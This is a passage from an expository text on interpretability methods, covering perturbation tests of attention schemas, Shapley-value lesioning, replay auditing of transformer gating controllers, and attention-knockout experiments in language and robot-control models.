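To find out what a particular trained network relies on, we have to disturb that network rather than remove a part and train again. Suppose a researcher deletes g from network A, the toy network in which g chooses between two signals, and then trains the network again. Training could produce network B, which reads the cue directly and answers perfectly. The researcher would see no deficit, although g did all the selecting in the original. A deficit would be ambiguous too, because it may only mean that the task became harder to learn.

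But the trained agents had never seen a blank grid, and its unfamiliarity alone might have impaired their performance. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, tried a milder disturbance and also tested whether an agent would learn a schema without one built in. Their agent had a second grid containing a black square that didn't follow the window. The agent had to move the square itself and earned no reward for where it put it. The game was otherwise much the same, with a maximum of 4 points for tracking.

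| The square in the second grid | Tracking (max 4) | Catching (max 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent moves it, undisturbed | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Always copies the window | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Moves at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Absent throughout training | −0.39 | −0.84 |

Removing the square from a trained agent lowered its tracking score by 4.56 points, and moving the square at random lowered it by 2.81. Piefke and colleagues consider random movement the better control because the agent still receives the kind of input it was trained on. But the 2.81-point drop isn't a clean measure of how much the square's information helped. The random square started at the window and dropped one row per step, as the window did, so a decoder could still locate the window from it 40% of the time. When the square was in the wrong place, it may also have misled the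 agent, which would hurt tracking more than providing no information.

The learned square was a loose schema. A decoder located the window 61% of the time from the square alone, 60% from the picture alone and 81% from both, compared with 1.6% for guessing. The square was often in a different column from the window, so it gave the agent hints about the window's position rather than an exact copy, but the hints were just as useful.

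How much the agent needed the square depended on the noise. Piefke and colleagues trained one agent at each of five noise levels, and moving the square at random lowered the score most at the 50% level. At 100%, moving it hardly lowered the score, because every pixel outside the window is black and the agent can find the window without help. A decoder could still locate the window better from the learned square than from a random one. The agent had therefore learned a signal that tracked its attention but barely used it, much like the idle g in network B. With only one agent per noise level, the comparison between levels is only suggestive.

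### Networks that judge each other's attention

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) studied this question in transformers. They adapted a design from *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* by Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023). The schema in this design is a trained module that predicts the network's final attention scores and produces a mask that sets some of those scores to zero. Through the mask, the schema helps control which parts of the image the network uses, in addition to modelling its attention.

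The networks learned to sort photographs into two classes, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Those with a schema did no better than those without. Farrell and colleagues then recorded one network's attention scores and scrambled half of the records. They trained the last layers of another network to tell genuine records from scrambled ones, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

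| | Judging network has a schema | Judging network has none |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded network has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Recorded network has none | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the recorded network a schema made far more difference than giving the judge one. Farrell and colleagues suggest that learning to predict its own attention also makes a network's attention more regular, and so easier for others to read. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the records from networks with a schema were taken after the mask, and a pattern with many zeros may just be easier to tell from a scrambled one.

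Pairs of networks also coloured in pictures together, earning points for new pixels and losing some when both picked the same pixel. Pairs in which both had a schema averaged 2.04 points, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without one 1.76. Farrell and colleagues checked that the benefit didn't come merely from added complexity by having networks learn a second image-sorting task, where the schema gave no advantage. But they only compared networks trained with the whole module to networks trained without it. They didn't switch off the mask or the prediction in a trained network, so we can't tell which of them the networks were using.

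Liu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the components, but again made the changes before training. In cooperative games, they compared agents with no mask and agents whose mask acted on the attention scores, the output of attention or the choice of action. The two best results came from masking the attention scores and from feeding the module's prediction of attention to the part that chose actions. The researchers call the results preliminary and the schema's advantage over other arrangements marginal.

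### What a unit responds to and what it does to the output

A controller also has to act on the right units. A common account in neuroscience is that attention strengthens neurons according to what they respond to, so attending to red raises the activity of neurons that respond most to red. Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, compared this rule with one based on how each unit affects the output. They used a *convolutional network*, an image-recognition network in which each unit responds to a pattern in one part of the picture. The network had already been trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object and, with 13 convolutional layers, was much larger than the ball-catching agents.

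Lindsay and Miller replaced the final layer with 20 yes-or-no detectors, for categories such as toaster and bathtub. They then made the task hard by laying two photographs over each other, or putting four in a grid. Without attention, the detectors were right 64.4% of the time on overlaid photographs and 55.6% on grids, where guessing gives 50%. To simulate attention to a category, the experimenters multiplied the activity of the units in a layer by

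1 + β·f

where β is the strength of attention and f is one of two numbers. The *tuning value* is the unit's average response to the category, minus its average response to all images, divided by the standard deviation of its responses. The *gradient value* is how much a small increase in the unit's activity would reduce the network's error. Lindsay and Miller averaged both over all the units that look for the same pattern.

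Tuning depends on the connections leading into a unit, and the gradient depends on the connections leading out of it. An invented example shows how they come apart. A toaster detector computes its score from two units:

score = 2p − q

Unit p averages 3 on pictures of toasters, and unit q averages 2, perhaps because q responds to kitchen tiles. Both average 1 on other pictures. The score is then 4 for toasters and 1 for other pictures. Attention based on tuning would strengthen both units because both prefer toasters, but strengthening q lowers the toaster score.

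In the real network, the correlation between tuning and gradient values rose from about 0.2 in the early layers to about 0.5 in the late layers. Even close to the output, some units that strongly preferred a category had gradient values near or below zero. The choice of rule therefore mattered most in the middle layers, where the gradient rule did significantly better. At the last convolutional layer the two rules did about equally well, and the tuning rule raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on overlaid photographs and 22.8 on grids. These are best-case figures, since Lindsay and Miller picked the most effective strength for each layer and category. Reversing the sign of the tuning values made performance worse, so changing activity in any arbitrary way wasn't enough to produce the gains.

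When Lindsay and Miller applied the gradient rule in an early layer of this network, the changes in activity there didn't follow the units' tuning, but the changes in the last layer did. Someone who recorded only from the last layer would have found the textbook pattern and wrongly inferred that the rule was based on tuning.

Better discrimination also didn't account for all of the gains. In a separate task with striped patterns, attending to an orientation mainly made the detectors more likely to output "yes", while attending to a quadrant of the image raised d′, the sensitivity measure used in the monkey experiments, by more.

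Lindsay and Miller set the attention by hand, so their experiment shows what such a controller could achieve, but not whether any trained network or brain contains one. They think a brain could learn to send signals to the units that have the right effects. *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance*, a later study with a similar network, treats this as unknown. It also separates two changes that attention causes together in brains, and finds that amplifying responses improves performance but shifting receptive fields doesn't. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* raises the concern that a yes-or-no detector constrains attention less than a network that must still choose among 1,000 categories, where favouring one category may reduce accuracy on others.

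### 1.8 million units in a cueing task

Miguel Eckstein's group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, looked for attention in convolutional networks that had no mechanism for it. They used a cueing task, in which a box or an arrow marks the place where a faint target is likely to appear. People detect the target better when it appears there. The group trained the networks on noisy images, rewarding only accuracy. *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, by Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein, reports that the networks benefited from cues about as much as an ideal observer does, which is a calculation that makes the best possible use of the image. If the target usually appears at the cued place, evidence from there deserves more weight, and training for accuracy tends to produce this weighting.

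Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein then examined 180,000 units in each of ten networks and sorted them by how they responded to the target and the cue at each location (*Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks*). As well as the familiar units that a cue excites, they found units that a cue inhibits and units that add up signals from both locations. The most surprising were "location-opponent" units, whose activity rises with a target and cue at one location and falls with a target and cue at the other. The group found all of these types again when it reanalysed recordings from the superior colliculus of mice. One further type from the networks did not appear in the mouse recordings, according to the university's account of the work, *AI helps explain how covert attention works and uncovers new neuron types* (Fernandez, 2025).

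All of this evidence comes from recording units' responses. Fernandez mentions no experiment in which the group switched units off, and Srivastava and Eckstein, in *Mechanisms of a Convolutional Neural Network that Learns to Covertly Attend*, describe the project as an analysis of response properties. A location-opponent unit might set how much weight each location gets, or it might equally reflect a weighting that other units have already done, as a V4 neuron seems to. Finding the same responses in mice doesn't show which is right, since a by-product could appear in both the network and mice.

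The missing experiment would be easy to run. One could hold the location-opponent units at their average activity and check whether the benefit of the cue shrinks, then repeat this with an equal number of other units in the same layer as a control. If the benefit shrank only when the location-opponent units were held, they would be much better candidates for a controller.

### When switching off one unit shows nothing

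Even that experiment could miss a controller if the network has a second one that can take over. For example, a network might have two units, A and B, and a task that it performs either perfectly (a score of 1) or not at all (a score of 0).

| Units left on | Score if either unit suffices | Score if the task needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

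If either of two units is enough to perform the task, switching them off one at a time doesn't affect performance, even though the network fails when both are off. Switching off a component in a language model can similarly understate its role, because later components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, disturbed the units and connections of a small network that plays an arcade game, first one at a time and then in combinations. They found that the single disturbances gave a biased picture of each part's contribution. To get one number per part from all the combinations, they used the *Shapley value*, a game-theory method for dividing a team's earnings fairly among its members.

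The calculation starts with every unit switched off. We switch the units on one by one and note how much the score rises when each unit's turn comes. A unit's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. Two units have only two orders. If either unit suffices and A goes first, A raises the score from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B goes first, B gets the 1 and A gets nothing. Each unit therefore has a value of ½, and the values add up to the full score. Written out for n units, with v(S) as the score when only the units in the set S are on, the value of unit i is

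φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of units in S. The number of sets doubles with every added unit, so for 20 units there are already about a million. Larger networks need an estimate from a random sample of orders.

A Shapley value doesn't show *how* a unit contributes. If the task needs both A and B, the unit added second always gets the 1, so each has a value of ½, the same as when either suffices. Single lesions distinguish the two cases, because switching off either unit destroys performance only when the task needs both. So does a difference of differences, v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), which is −1 when either unit suffices and +1 when the task needs both. The combinations used to calculate the Shapley values already contain this information, but averaging them loses it.

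Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, extended the method to contributions that vary over time and compared them with the units' recorded activity. In their toy examples and artificial networks, a unit's activity did not reliably indicate its contribution, because the connections after the unit transform its output. The toaster example has the same structure, since q is most active when there is a toaster but only lowers the toaster score.

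The method credits each unit with a share of whatever the score measures. If the score is accuracy, g would get credit in the repaired version of network C, because disturbing g lowers accuracy even though the cue does all the selecting. When looking for controllers, the score v(S) should instead measure the selection effect, such as the output's sensitivity to one input minus its sensitivity to the other, which would give g zero credit in that network.

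## Replaying a controller's outputs with the wrong inputs

Switching a controller off removes both the usual strength of its output and the way that output varies with the input, so a drop in performance could come from losing either one. A more precise test keeps the outputs but pairs them with the wrong inputs. Li and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure, *Frozen-Controller Auditing*, and applied it to their own transformer gate and to a model from another group. "Frozen" means training has finished and the weights stay fixed.

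The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model normally on a text and record every value the controller produces, at every layer and token.
2. Switch the controller off and run the same text again with the recorded values in its place. This is a *replay*, and its output must be identical to the original. If it isn't, the replay is faulty and the remaining results are worthless.
3. Alter the record, replay it, and measure how much the negative log-likelihood (NLL) rises.

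### Why the recording comes first

A controller computes its output from the model's activations. If an experimenter changes that output at one layer, the later activations change too, and a controller that is still running will respond to them.

Suppose a running value h starts at 0. Layer 1 adds 4·g₁ and layer 2 adds 8·g₂. The controller sets g₁ to 1, then computes g₂ as 1 − h/8. In a normal run, h is 4 after layer 1, so g₂ is 0.5 and the output is 4 + 4 = 8. If we then force g₁ to 0.5, h is 2 after layer 1. If the controller keeps running, it raises g₂ to 0.75 and the output is 2 + 6 = 8, as before, so g₁ appears to have no effect. If we instead hold g₂ at its recorded value of 0.5, the output is 2 + 4 = 6, which shows the effect of g₁.

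In another network, the controller's response might make the damage worse. Recording the controller's outputs first rules out both possibilities. But the replay then measures only the effect of the altered values, not how well the model would perform with its controller still responding.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, took the same precaution to test what the controller carries rather than the controller itself. Their 781-million-parameter model has four residual streams per token instead of one, and learned matrices mix them. They recorded and froze the matrices, set two streams to zero, then restored one of the two. After zeroing streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the change in the output, measured by KL divergence, while restoring stream 1 undid 67%. Because the matrices were frozen, changes in mixing can't explain the difference. Replay is also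 used in training. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) replays a router's recorded expert choices so that a model trains with the same experts it used when generating text.

### Five ways to alter the record

The table shows each alteration on an invented model with two layers and two inputs of three tokens each. Each row lists the gate values that the experimenter replays while the model processes input 1.

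| Record | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1's own | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | Everything |
| Input 2's | 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | Real values, and any pattern tied to layer or position |
| Input 1's, shuffled across tokens | 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | Each layer's values, but not which token each belongs to |
| Average by layer and position | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | Patterns common to all inputs |
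| One average per layer | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | Differences between layers |
| One overall average | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | Overall strength only |

Li and colleagues exchanged records between inputs so that no input kept its own. They shuffled each layer separately, and also tried combining the exchange with the shuffle. They calculated the averages from 512 passages of Wikipedia text and tested the models on 512 others, so the test passages did not contribute to the averages.

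The average by layer and position helps to interpret the others. A gate might always be high on the first few tokens, whatever they are. Its values would then vary between tokens, but a fixed list of numbers could replace it. This average keeps such a pattern and removes everything that depends on the text's content.

Replacing a controller's output with constants is an older idea. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) did this to the attention weights of pretrained language models. Earlier, other researchers had shuffled attention weights in text classifiers.

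### The two models

Li and colleagues call their gated model FeatureGate. Its controller computes one gate value per layer and token from four statistics, including how spread out the attention weights are and how large the layer's update is. They trained seven copies with 76 million parameters and 24 layers, each from a different random start, and three copies with 504 million parameters and 40 layers. FeatureGate predicts text one byte (usually a single letter) at a time.

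The other model, MUDDPythia-1.4B, has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers. It uses a design by Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *MUDDFormer*. A layer in an ordinary transformer receives the output of the layer before it. In MUDDPythia, it receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers:

input to the next layer at token t = Σⱼ aⱼ(t) · hⱼ(t)

where hⱼ(t) is the output of layer j at token t, and aⱼ(t) is its weight. A small network computes the weights from the latest layer's output at that token and adds a fixed, learned part. Each layer has four sets of weights, for its queries, keys, values and residual stream. An attention head can therefore match tokens using information from layer 3 and copy information from layer 10.

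This controller chooses among layers, so its averages differ slightly in form. The per-layer average keeps one fixed weight for each earlier layer in each of the four sets. Instead of using an overall average, Li and colleagues gave all earlier layers equal weight and preserved only the sum of the weights.

The table gives the rise in NLL, per byte for FeatureGate and per token for MUDDPythia. The FeatureGate figure for the combined alteration follows from the effects Li and colleagues report.

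| Record | FeatureGate 76M | FeatureGate 504M | MUDDPythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another input's | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 1.9067 |
| Shuffled across tokens | 0.0019 | 0.0016 | 2.9637 |
| Another input's, shuffled | 0.0019 | – | 3.0059 |
| Average by layer and position | 0.0006 | – | 1.0190 |
| One average per layer | 0.0013 | 0.0012 | 1.9798 |
| Overall average or equal weights | 0.098 | 0.2053 | 7.4237 |

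### FeatureGate works almost as well with fixed gates

Replacing every gate value in the smaller FeatureGate with one number per layer raised the NLL by about 0.0013. Li and colleagues had decided before the test to treat a rise as practically small if its 95% confidence interval stayed below 0.002, and this rise met that criterion. Every alteration raised the NLL in all seven copies, so the effect wasn't zero. Replacing all the gate values with a single number raised the NLL about 76 times as much as using one number per layer, so the differences between layers matter far more than the gate's response to the text.

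They summarise the result as *retention*, the share of the possible loss that the fixed values avoid:

retention = 1 − (rise with one average per layer) / (rise with the differences between layers removed)

This is 1 − 0.001177/0.205301, or 99.43%, for the larger FeatureGate and 98.70% for the smaller one. Removing the differences between layers degraded performance roughly twice as much in the larger model as in the smaller one, but removing the variation between tokens degraded it no more than in the smaller one.

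Training a model with fixed gates from the start gave a similar result. On Wikipedia text, 76-million-parameter models with fixed gates, one learned constant per layer, reached a *perplexity* of 3.084, against 3.086 for FeatureGate. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the NLL, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 3 does as well, on average, as an even guess among three options. At 504 million parameters, FeatureGate did slightly better than the fixed gates, so the varying gate may help a little during training even if the finished model barely uses it.

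### MUDDPythia depends on the match

A null result could also mean that the test is insensitive, but the same procedure found losses in MUDDPythia that Li and colleagues describe as roughly a thousand times larger. Their figure compares a loss per token with a loss per byte. If a token averages about four bytes, the gap shrinks to several hundredfold, which is still enough to show that the test can detect dependence. Replaying MUDDPythia's own record reproduced its normal NLL exactly, so replaying alone didn't cause the losses.

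To separate the effect of exchanging inputs from that of shuffling tokens, Li and colleagues average each effect over both settings of the other. The effect of using another input's record is

½ · [1.9067 + (3.0059 − 2.9637)] = 0.974

The first term is the cost of exchanging records with the tokens in order, and the second is the extra cost when the tokens are already shuffled. The effect of shuffling is

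½ · [2.9637 + (3.0059 − 1.9067)] = 2.031

Exchanging records does much more harm when the tokens are in order (1.91) than when they are shuffled (0.04), so the average of 0.974 describes neither case well. The difference between the two effects is the interaction, 3.0059 − 1.9067 − 2.9637 = −1.865. It is negative because both alterations break the same match between the weights and the words they belong to. Once shuffling has broken that match, taking the record from another text does little further harm. FeatureGate shows the same pattern, but the effects are tiny.

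Even the 1.91 combines the model's need for the right weights with any harm the wrong weights do. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value does harm. It can delete information that later layers need, or it can "spoof" them by inserting false information. They searched for the constant that does the least damage and tested it on GPT-2 small's name-completion task. For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 33% of the loss with the component's average and 18% of the loss with a value from another input.

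In MUDDPythia, we can separate the effect of misleading values from that of missing information by comparing another input's record (1.91) with the average by layer and position (1.02). Neither contains anything about the current text, and both preserve patterns tied to position, so the additional 0.89 must come from misleading values. Missing information alone accounts for at most 1.02, and some other fixed record might lower that figure. A loss of 1.02 is large for a language model, but it is about half of the 1.91 from exchanged records.

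### How 73% retention can go with a large loss

The retention formula gives MUDDPythia 1 − 1.9798/7.4237 = 73.3%, which might suggest that most of the model's ability survives with fixed weights. Perplexity gives a different picture:

| Record | NLL | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 2.87 | 18 |
| Average by layer and position | 3.89 | 49 |
| One average per layer | 4.85 | 127 |
| Equal weights for all earlier layers | 10.29 | about 29,000 |

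With fixed weights, the model's perplexity rises from 18 to 127. Retention is high only because the comparison is with a model that no longer works, whose perplexity is 29,000. Li and colleagues therefore advise reporting retention together with the rise in NLL, and comparing retention only within one model. FeatureGate's 98.70% and MUDDPythia's 73.3% are measured against different reference conditions, so the 25-point gap between them has no clear meaning.

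A drop in a frozen model's performance also doesn't measure the value of the design. Xiao and colleagues trained 405-million-parameter models and got perplexities of 11.27 with fixed weights and 10.83 with varying ones. The difference in NLL is 0.04, compared with 1.98 when Li and colleagues fixed the weights of a trained model. The models and test texts differ, but not by enough to explain a fiftyfold gap. A network trained with fixed weights can learn to do without varying ones, just as network A could learn to do without g.

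### A similar test on a much larger model

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model that also has four residual streams per token. At each attention or feed-forward step, a mixing matrix computed afresh for each token exchanges information between the streams. In layers 0 to 21 of the 43, replacing each matrix with its average raised perplexity by 0.2%, while replacing it with one that leaves the streams unmixed raised perplexity by 41.4%. NLL rose by about 0.002 and 0.347 respectively, which would give a retention of 99.4%. As in FeatureGate, the fixed pattern of mixing matters, but its variation between tokens hardly does.

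This audit was incomplete because Zhao and colleagues replaced only the mixing matrices. The weights that control reading from and writing to the streams could still respond to the disturbance. But they did test the model on six benchmarks as well as on ordinary text, which mattered in another experiment. There, they kept only the two largest of the four writing weights for each token and rescaled them to preserve their sum. Perplexity rose by 14%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.8% to 58.2%, while no other benchmark fell by more than 1.3 points.

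An average over ordinary text can therefore hide a severe loss on one kind of task. Averaging the early mixing matrices lowered the GSM8K score by only 1.4 points, so the small effect of averaging them seems real. Li and colleagues tested FeatureGate only on general text, so its gates could still matter for rarer kinds of input.

### Variation, dependence and skipped computation

People often call a model "dynamic" when its controller's output varies. Li and colleagues distinguish that variation from the model's dependence on it and from skipped computation. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

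*The controller's output varies.* Recording it is enough to show this, and it holds for both FeatureGate and MUDDPythia.

Testing whether a model depends on how its controller's outputs vary with the input requires disturbing the match between outputs and inputs. MUDDPythia depends strongly on this variation, while FeatureGate hardly depends on it at all.

*The model skips computation.* Testing this claim requires counting the layers that run and timing the model. Neither model skips any computation. FeatureGate's average gate value of about 0.6 doesn't mean it does 40% less computation, because a layer has to compute its full output before a gate can scale it. FeatureGate took 25.3 milliseconds per batch of text, compared with 19.4 for the same network without gates, because the controller adds computation.

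None of these properties implies the next. A network with no controller, cut to a fixed 15 layers, ran 37% faster than the 24-layer one, with some loss of accuracy. A mixture-of-experts router avoids computation, but that doesn't show that its choices suit the tokens. A gate can reduce computation if training prepares the model for it. *What Layers When* (2025) adds a penalty during training so that its gates learn which parts of the network matter for a given token. Li and colleagues instead skipped layers with low gate values in an already trained FeatureGate, and skipping enough layers to be useful made the model much worse.

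### From dependence to selection

The evidence for strong dependence comes from a single trained copy of MUDDPythia, tested on Wikipedia text rather than on its training mixture. The confidence intervals cover variation between passages but not between training runs, so other copies might behave differently.

Exchanging or shuffling a record can also change the size of the updates, because the same values then multiply different activations. Suppose a layer's updates at two tokens have sizes 10 and 1, and the gates are 0.9 and 0.1. The gated updates then have sizes 9 and 0.1. Swapping the gates changes these sizes to 1 and 0.9, so the total falls from 9.1 to 1.9. Part of the loss in performance may therefore come from updates of the wrong size rather than from choosing the wrong source. Li and colleagues acknowledge that matching the controller's values does not match the updates.

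More importantly, any kind of damage raises NLL, so MUDDPythia's weights could be like g in the repaired version of network C, which affected the answer without selecting anything. The weights choose among layers, and some of them feed the queries and keys that determine which tokens a head attends to. They may well affect selection between tokens, but the replay results would look much the same if they didn't.

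A test for selection could use prompts with two possible sources and a cue that picks one, such as "The red box holds a key. The blue box holds a coin. The red box holds a". A second prompt is the same but ends with "The blue box holds a". The experimenter records the controller's outputs on both prompts, then replays the blue record on the red prompt. Because the mask hides later tokens, the two records are identical until the cue, so the replay changes only what happens from there on.

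If replaying the recorded outputs changes the answer from "key" to "coin", the controller may have selected the other box, or the outputs may have carried some trace of the word "coin". To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter can replay the same outputs on a prompt with a ring in the red box and a pen in the blue one. If the controller selects a box, the answer should be "pen", which was not in the prompt used for the recording.

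The selection effect is then a difference of differences. For each record, with the final sentence still naming the red box, the experimenter measures

S = (effect of changing the red box's item) − (effect of changing the blue box's item)

and subtracts S under the blue record from S under the red one. General damage could also make this difference positive, by weakening the model's response to the red box while its response to the blue box stays near zero. The experimenter should therefore check that the response to the blue box actually *increases* under the blue record. As a matched control, one could replay a record from another prompt that also ends by asking about the red box, choosing one that changes the updates by a similar amount. If the controller's output matters because it selects a box, this record should leave the answer with the red box.

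## Blocking attention between chosen tokens

Replaying a record replaces all of a controller's outputs on a text at once. With attention heads, an experimenter can change a single output, the weight that one token gives to another. An *attention knockout* prevents chosen tokens from attending to certain others and leaves the remaining connections open. Suppose a model completes the prompt about the red and blue boxes by attending from the last token to "key". Blocking that connection should then prevent the model from producing the answer.

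The method comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, who wanted to know how a language model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". It has five steps:

1. Choose the source tokens, whose information the test will withhold, such as the subject "Beats Music".
2. Choose the receiving tokens. Geva and colleagues used the last token, where the model predicts the next word.
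3. Choose the heads and layers. They blocked every head in several neighbouring layers.
4. In those heads, set the match scores between the receiving and source tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so the source tokens get a weight of zero. The ordinary mask hides later tokens in the same way.
5. Let the softmax compute the remaining weights, run the rest of the model as usual, and compare the probability of "Apple" with its probability in an undisturbed run.

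Geva and colleagues tested about 1,200 facts on each of two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, using only facts that the model already completed correctly. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. Information about the relation ("is owned by") therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject. Activation patching can find where a model holds a piece of information, while blocking attention tests when that information moves from one place to another.

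### The remaining weights get larger

The softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so blocking one token increases the weights of the others. If the blocked tokens had a total weight of b, every remaining weight becomes

new aⱼ = aⱼ / (1 − b)

Suppose a head assigns weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three tokens with values 10, 2 and 4. The table compares blocking the first token before the softmax with setting its weight to zero afterwards.

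| | Weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 7.0 |
| Score masked before the softmax | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Weight set to zero after the softmax | 0, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.0 |

Masking removes the first token's contribution and multiplies the other two tokens' contributions by 2.5. Zeroing the first token's weight after the softmax removes only its contribution (0.6 × 10 = 6) and leaves the others unchanged. But the weights then sum to 0.4, which never happens in normal use, so later layers may receive an unusually small update.

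The two versions differ most when the blocked token has a large weight and almost no payload, as the first token of a text often does (an "attention sink"). If the first value in the example were 0 instead of 10, zeroing its weight would change nothing, while masking would raise the output from 1.0 to 2.5. Any effect of masking would then come from amplifying the other tokens. Running both versions takes little extra effort and helps show whether this is happening.

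Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, tested both masking and zeroing on π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. It plans 50 movements at a time, with one token for each. They blocked the first and last of these tokens in every layer. In 250 attempts at simulated kitchen tasks, the model succeeded 45.2% of the time without blocking. The success rate rose by 3.2 percentage points with masking and 2.8 with zeroing, but neither change was statistically reliable. The two methods would be expected to give similar results here, because the two tokens received only about 5% of the attention among movement tokens, which left little weight to redistribute.

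*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to Mamba models, which have no attention heads and pass information forward through a running state. A matrix can still express how much each earlier token contributes to each later one, and the experimenters set chosen entries to zero. No softmax follows, so the other entries don't grow, as is also the case when attention weights are zeroed after the softmax. On 672 facts, blocking the subject in the later middle layers lowered the right answer's probability, as it did in GPT-2.

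Endy and colleagues also found that blocking the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 pushed the right answer's probability close to 1, however low it had been before. They don't explain this result, but it shows that a large effect needn't mean the blocked connection was supplying the answer.

### One layer, several layers or all of them

Blocking attention in a single layer locates a connection most precisely but can miss one that matters, because a token that can't attend to the source in layer 10 may get the same information in layer 11. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the network. Blocking attention in all layers removes the direct route but doesn't show which layers use it.

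In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared blocking attention in all layers with blocking it in one layer at a time. On a set of ten long robot tasks, π0.5 succeeded 93.5% of the time. Preventing its movement tokens from attending to the text in all layers lowered this to 39.0%, but doing so in one layer at a time hardly changed it. Blocking attention to the camera images in all layers lowered success to zero, and blocking it in only the most vulnerable layer lowered it to 4%. Movement tokens thus depend on the images at a narrow point in the network. Testing only individual layers would have missed their dependence on the text.

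The width of the window also affects comparisons between models. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the layers in the smallest network that Endy and colleagues tested. They found that the knockout impaired the smallest models much more than the larger ones, and they recommend narrower windows for small models.

The same problem arises with heads. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied a model that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, one fine-tuned version still chose the option with the right name on 66.9% of questions. They then blocked attention to each option's name from the token where the model scores that option, in every head of layers 14 to 17 of 28. This cut the figure to 16.2%, while accuracy on unaltered questions stayed at 90%. Replacing the output of any single head with its average changed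 the figure by at most 8.8 points. Before the experiment, they had predicted in writing that the model would use the names in the first third of the network. That prediction failed, which is a good argument for moving the window of blocked layers through the whole network.

### Matching brackets

A knockout can also help to settle whether a network uses something that a probe can decode. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the network has to know the most recently opened bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. The *depth* is the number of brackets still open, which goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in ([{}]).

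A probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the probe's directions from the network's activations didn't lower accuracy on four harder versions of the task. A second probe estimated the distance between brackets in the nesting. Removing eight of its directions lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5.

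The second layer's head gave more than 98% of its attention weight to the matching opening bracket. Sharma and colleagues blocked that connection and measured accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart. Accuracy fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 when they blocked a random connection. With the matching connection blocked, the networks were right about 2–5% of the time, roughly what guessing among the 20 to 40 bracket types would give.

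The random connection is a weak control, however. It shares the remaining 2% of the weight with all the other connections, so blocking it removes almost no weight and barely changes the rest. Blocking the main connection multiplies every other weight by more than 50. The comparison shows that the loss is specific to the main connection, but part of the loss could come from the increase in the other weights.

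In a patching experiment, Sharma and colleagues changed an opening bracket to the wrong type, then restored the clean activations at the closing position. Restoring them just before the second layer's attention never recovered the right answer, and restoring them just after it always did. They point out that the second result was inevitable, because everything after that point depends only on the restored values. The first result is more informative because it shows that the closing position didn't contain the bracket's type until the head brought it there.

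The result for depth is also limited, because Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on the final layer's output. The head has already retrieved the bracket by then, so removing depth there can't affect where it attends. When they instead removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that the head probably uses this information to direct its attention, though they report no comparison with random directions for this test. Depth and distance therefore seem unnecessary for the final prediction only after the head has retrieved the bracket.

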